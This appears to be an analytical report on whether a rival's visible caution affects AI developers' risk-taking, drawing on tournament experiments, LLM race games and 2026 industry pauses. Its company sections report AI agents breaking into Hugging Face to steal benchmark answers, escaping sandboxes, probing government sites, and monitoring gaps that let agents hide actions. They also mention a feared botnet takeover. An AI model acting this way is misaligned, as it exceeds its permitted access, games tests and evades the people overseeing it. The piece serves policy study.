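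Nieken and Sliwka's subjects chose simultaneously, so each could respond only to what they expected the other to do. The results support the reasoning about leads and luck, but the experiment didn't test whether *seeing* a leader act cautiously changes how a rival behaves.

*Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012) reports an experiment in which players learned how they were doing partway through a two-person tournament. The model predicts that both leaders and laggards will sometimes choose risky tactics. Players followed its predictions 78 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of the time when it predicted the safe tactic. They were apparently more reluctant to gamble than the model predicted, which would weaken any temptation that a cautious leader creates.

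Other evidence on laggards is mixed. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) summarises an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people managed investment portfolios and could see their rank. Those behind moved towards assets that usually do a little worse than average but occasionally pay off very well, while those ahead moved towards assets with the reverse pattern. The same paper describes work by Taylor on mutual fund managers, which found that leaders took more risk after an interim review and laggards took less, the opposite of the standard prediction.

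Outside the laboratory, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examines professional teams in two-stage contests. The results did not support the theoretical prediction that a team trailing after the first stage will take more risk because it has nothing to lose. A laggard's willingness to take risks therefore seems to depend on the setting, and a leader's caution won't necessarily increase it.

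One tournament experiment did vary what competitors could see. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 Norwegian students play 15 rounds. In the main version, each member of a group of four began every round with 100 units and could bet any part of them on a lottery. They had a 20 percent chance of getting back four times the bet and otherwise lost it. Whoever ended the round with the most units won 100 kroner.

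The best strategy was to bet nothing. If the other three players bet, a player who bet nothing would win whenever all three lost, which would happen 51 percent of the time. A bet paid off only 20 percent of the time. Yet most players bet, and they bet more when they learned the winner's total after each round.

| Version | Average bet | Rounds in which a player bet nothing | Rounds in which a player bet everything |
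|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no news of the winner | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players, no news of the winner | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four players, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |

The winner's total in one round also strongly affected the others' bets in the next. This is evidence that information about competitors can increase risk-taking, but the information was different from news of a careful rival. Players heard only about winners, who had often bet and been lucky, and never about people who had made the same bet and lost.

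The difference also appeared in the first round, before any news arrived. Among players who expected to hear about winners, 93 percent bet something, compared with 80 percent of those who didn't. Knowing that results would be public may have made the contest feel more competitive. If so, publishing a ranking of AI developers by capability could encourage risk in a way that publishing their safety practices would not.

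### Language models in the same race

GPT-5.4-nano, one of the language models that Pham and colleagues tested, worked unsafely 54 percent of the time over the first five rounds of two-player races, almost the same as the 56 percent for people. But the opponent's last move, the best predictor of human choices, was a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. It carried 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model of the human decisions and 7 percent in the equivalent model for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither statistical model predicted individual choices much better than guessing.

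Claude Sonnet 5 looked more like the human players in this respect, with 51 percent of the weight on the opponent's last move. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43 percent, but this doesn't show that the model was reciprocating. Opus 5 nearly always worked unsafely when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent. Its opponent was another copy of Opus 5 that behaved the same way, so the opponent's last move just reflected the level of risk.

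Racing a model against a copy of itself is a poor way to study visible caution. Each model mostly faces rivals about as careful as it is, so few races show how a reckless model treats a careful rival, or the reverse. Scripted opponents would solve this, and more cheaply than in an experiment with people, because researchers could run the same model thousands of times against a leader that never cuts corners.

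In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano generally worked unsafely more often in last place than in the lead. The pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, with unsafe work at 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that being ahead didn't cause the leaders' higher rate, because the players most inclined to unsafe work tend to end up in the lead.

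Small changes in presentation also affected how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model whose understanding of the game the researchers checked, played. Its share of unsafe work rose from 52 to 61 percent when it was shown a correct summary of each choice's immediate consequences, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model different background stories. The stories changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. A response to a rival's caution could count as strategic only if it persisted despite such changes in wording.

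*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a repeated security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. It records the models' moves, their private reasoning and the public messages they send each other. In a race game, such records could show whether a model describes a slow rival as weak, as trustworthy or as a chance to get ahead. That description might not explain the model's choice, so researchers would still need to vary the rival's pace and see whether the model's behavior changed.

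## What AI companies did when a rival held back

A company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and its place at the frontier, which is much more than the few pounds a player could lose in those experiments. Leading AI developers publicly slowed parts of their work several times in 2026. In each case, it matters whether rivals could see the caution, whether any of them acted on it, whether they lowered their safety standards or merely moved faster (for example, by hiring more engineers while keeping all their tests), and what else could explain the timing.

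### What the companies said they would do

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

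The provision therefore lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to a reckless rival, but not a cautious one. If OpenAI can see a careful rival's safeguards, it loses the grounds for an adjustment. This makes caution a strategic complement under the provision, meaning that one company's caution gives the other more reason to be cautious. The provision is limited evidence of how OpenAI would behave, because no company would publish a rule under which it took more risk whenever a rival was careful. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the provision may not last.

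In January 2026, two chief executives suggested that they would pause if their competitors did. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither said what he would do if only one rival paused. A month later, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

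In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation the company wanted (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic was predicting that rivals would exploit a lone pause, but not that they would take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

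The same essay discussed AI that speeds up AI research. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. If rivals have similar tools, a company that pauses alone falls further behind each week than it once would have.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before Anthropic's essay appeared, saying that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must set the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Antitrust law might also prevent companies from agreeing on a pause (Felstead, 2026). A company could still slow down on its own and let its competitors see, so visible caution may be one of the few signals that competitors can lawfully send each other.

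The debate became more urgent in July, after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Employees of several AI companies then backed an open letter calling for internationally coordinated tools to slow AI development. The letter eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Experts told Fortune that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

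Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the usual name for this worry, the prisoner's dilemma. The term describes rivals exploiting a company's caution, but not that caution prompting them to take more risks. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned in a comment on the letter that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Seeing a rival move slowly would presumably ease that fear.

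### OpenAI slows down in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Rivals learned of the decision immediately.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed another slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. Unless word had leaked, no rival could have reacted to that pause while it lasted. But rivals could act on OpenAI's news that its largest planned run was still on hold and many Astra workloads remained paused. Smaller training runs continued.

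In the same document, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, a rare figure for part of the safety–speed tradeoff. With a fixed computing budget, a developer that added such monitoring could do about a sixth less of that work. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its systems. A rival could reasonably conclude that caution was slowing OpenAI down.

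However, competitors also learned from the Astra announcement that OpenAI had a model that might be able to attack well-defended targets by itself. A competitor that sped up after 7 August might have been trying to catch up with Astra rather than taking advantage of the delay.

Anthropic, the rival whose conduct in those weeks is best documented, became more careful. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems because an outside testing partner had misconfigured the network isolation. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

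Anthropic's caution was not necessarily a response to OpenAI's. Anthropic had incidents of its own to respond to, and its review was under way before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause. The Hugging Face attack had also shown every developer that test environments could fail, so both companies could have slowed down because they learned of the same danger at about the same time.

The commentator Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood on 19 August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. He also mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Hassabis for a body that would test models across the industry. A company that expected the government to vet its next model had reason to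 be careful whatever its competitors did.

### The September call to pace

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of AI agents had acted together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

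Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

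Rivals therefore saw a company promise to let itself be monitored and say it would like to slow down if others did. They did not see it slow down on its own, so the essay offered little for a laggard hoping to overtake it to exploit.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the supporters. This is the clearest case on record of leading developers responding to a rival's public stance.

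A company gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace, though, if it expects that the others won't slow down. Endorsing one may also have been the safest thing to say two months after an attack that alarmed the public and the industry's own staff. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, saw distrust as the critical barrier to a pause, because few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who had come from it.

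Other critics saw the proposal as a sign of strength. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the concern that a slowdown would entrench the largest labs just as smaller ones were trying to catch up.

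A laggard that shares this view may suspect that the leader is calling for restraint to preserve its lead, and refuse to slow down for that reason. It won't take the call as evidence that the leader is slow, so its refusal would differ from the response described in the claim about visible caution, in which the rival thinks it has found a weakness.

### A pause that outsiders could not follow

Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI paused again after another incident of its own. On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The 北京商报 report says OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in soon afterwards. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run and start a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and the company's paid services kept running normally,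 so the pause gave competitors no immediate opening to win its customers.

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026), training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Unless rivals had private information, they could have learned of the pause within a day, but not of the restart until 22 days after it happened.

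| Period | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | What OpenAI had told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September to 1 October | paused | paused |
| 1 to 23 October | running | paused |

A rival that relied on public statements was correctly informed during the six-day pause, but then believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused when it wasn't. A trailing company that rushed in October to take advantage of the pause would have been racing a competitor already back at work. If OpenAI had announced the restart immediately, it would have removed the temptation to rush, but it would also have looked less cautious.

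These dates could support a better test than the pauses themselves. Nobody can know what rivals would have done if OpenAI had hidden its caution, but for three weeks they had reason to believe OpenAI was still holding back when it no longer was. If rivals kept dated records of the safety tests they ran, waived or shortened, a researcher could compare those weeks with the pause itself and with the periods before and after. A drop in testing from 25 September until 23 October would suggest that the belief in a pause affected how much rivals tested. The periods are short, and big decisions about training take longer than a few days, so even good records might not settle the question.

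Other events happened in the same fortnight. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day. A rival that changed course that week could have been reacting to any of these events.

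Neither Reuters nor Beaumont mentions a rival that lowered its safety standards in response, but this is only weak evidence that none did. Companies announce models and pauses but have no reason to announce that they shortened a test, so a journalist would normally learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit.

Outsiders also disagreed about why OpenAI had stopped. *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026), from the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru, reported experts who doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors extra time and suspected that the pause was partly publicity. The abandoned training run counts against the idea that it was only publicity. But a rival that believed it was would see neither a slow competitor to overtake nor an example of restraint to follow.

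Even people with unusual access to a company may struggle to judge how careful it is. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A rival knows far less than these organisations do, and may see the pause without being able to tell how much it improved safety.

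Trump's reaction concerned a race between countries. Condon reported that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead allows a team to be careful, but Trump treated caution as a way to lose the American lead. Axios reported in July that American developers and policymakers similarly feared that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. The pauses were too short and too partial to test that forecast about Chinese developers.

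### The leader delays its next model

OpenAI's pauses are also an imperfect test of the claim because OpenAI may have been behind at the time. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead in the autumn of 2026, at least commercially, which would mean that OpenAI was a laggard when it paused in September. In the invented race with private harm, a laggard's visible caution encouraged the leader to be careful too, and only the leader's caution provoked a challenge.

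In November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reported on the 30th in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so delaying it delays everything that follows. This time the caution was public while it was happening, it came from the company that Karpf had described as winning, and rivals could plan around its minimum length.

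OpenAI first responded publicly by echoing the call for guardrails. By early December only a few days had passed, too few for a competitor to change its training schedule, let alone for outsiders to notice. A rival that looked faster in the new year might simply be following plans made in the summer. To show that Anthropic's delay encouraged corner-cutting, someone would need evidence that a rival had planned a safety measure before 30 November and dropped it afterwards because it saw a chance to get ahead.

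*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) predicted the opposite reaction, a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices press the others to match them. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

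If this works as he describes, caution is a strategic complement, meaning that one company's caution gives its rivals more reason to be cautious, because a visibly careless company finds it harder to recruit. Most of the race models leave out this effect on recruiting. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns practices that a rival can adopt without falling far behind, such as publishing an analysis of risks. A rival that delayed training a new model for months would fall much further behind.

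Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted part of the mechanism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He suggested that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits value it. His larger objection was that Anthropic also races to build more capable systems, which leads its competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei conceded some of this, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

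Competitors have therefore watched Anthropic be careful and fast at the same time. If they speed up, they may be responding more to its models than to its delays. The delay until January makes the two causes a little easier to tell apart, because this time Anthropic is showing caution without a new advance, though it can still work on its existing models.

Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thought that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside. The reason for a delay matters to a rival deciding how to respond, because a delay that Anthropic chose out of conviction might last even if a competitor caught up, while one that it needed anyway to repair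 its security would end when the repairs were done.

Amodei's statements leave a rival unsure whether Anthropic would match a pause. In January he said he would prefer a pause if everyone joined in. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, while arguing for slower progress and a law imposing speed limits. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a universal pause will never happen, but a competitor that wanted to slow down with Anthropic would have to guess how far Anthropic would go.

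The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed could make it easier to tell how AI companies respond the next time a rival holds back. Anthropic has begun working with them, and he wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Evaluators inside several companies could record when each company learned of a rival's delay and whether it then changed its tests. They would need to be in place before the delay began, because evaluators who arrived later would find little evidence of a test that a company had quietly dropped from the next year's plan.
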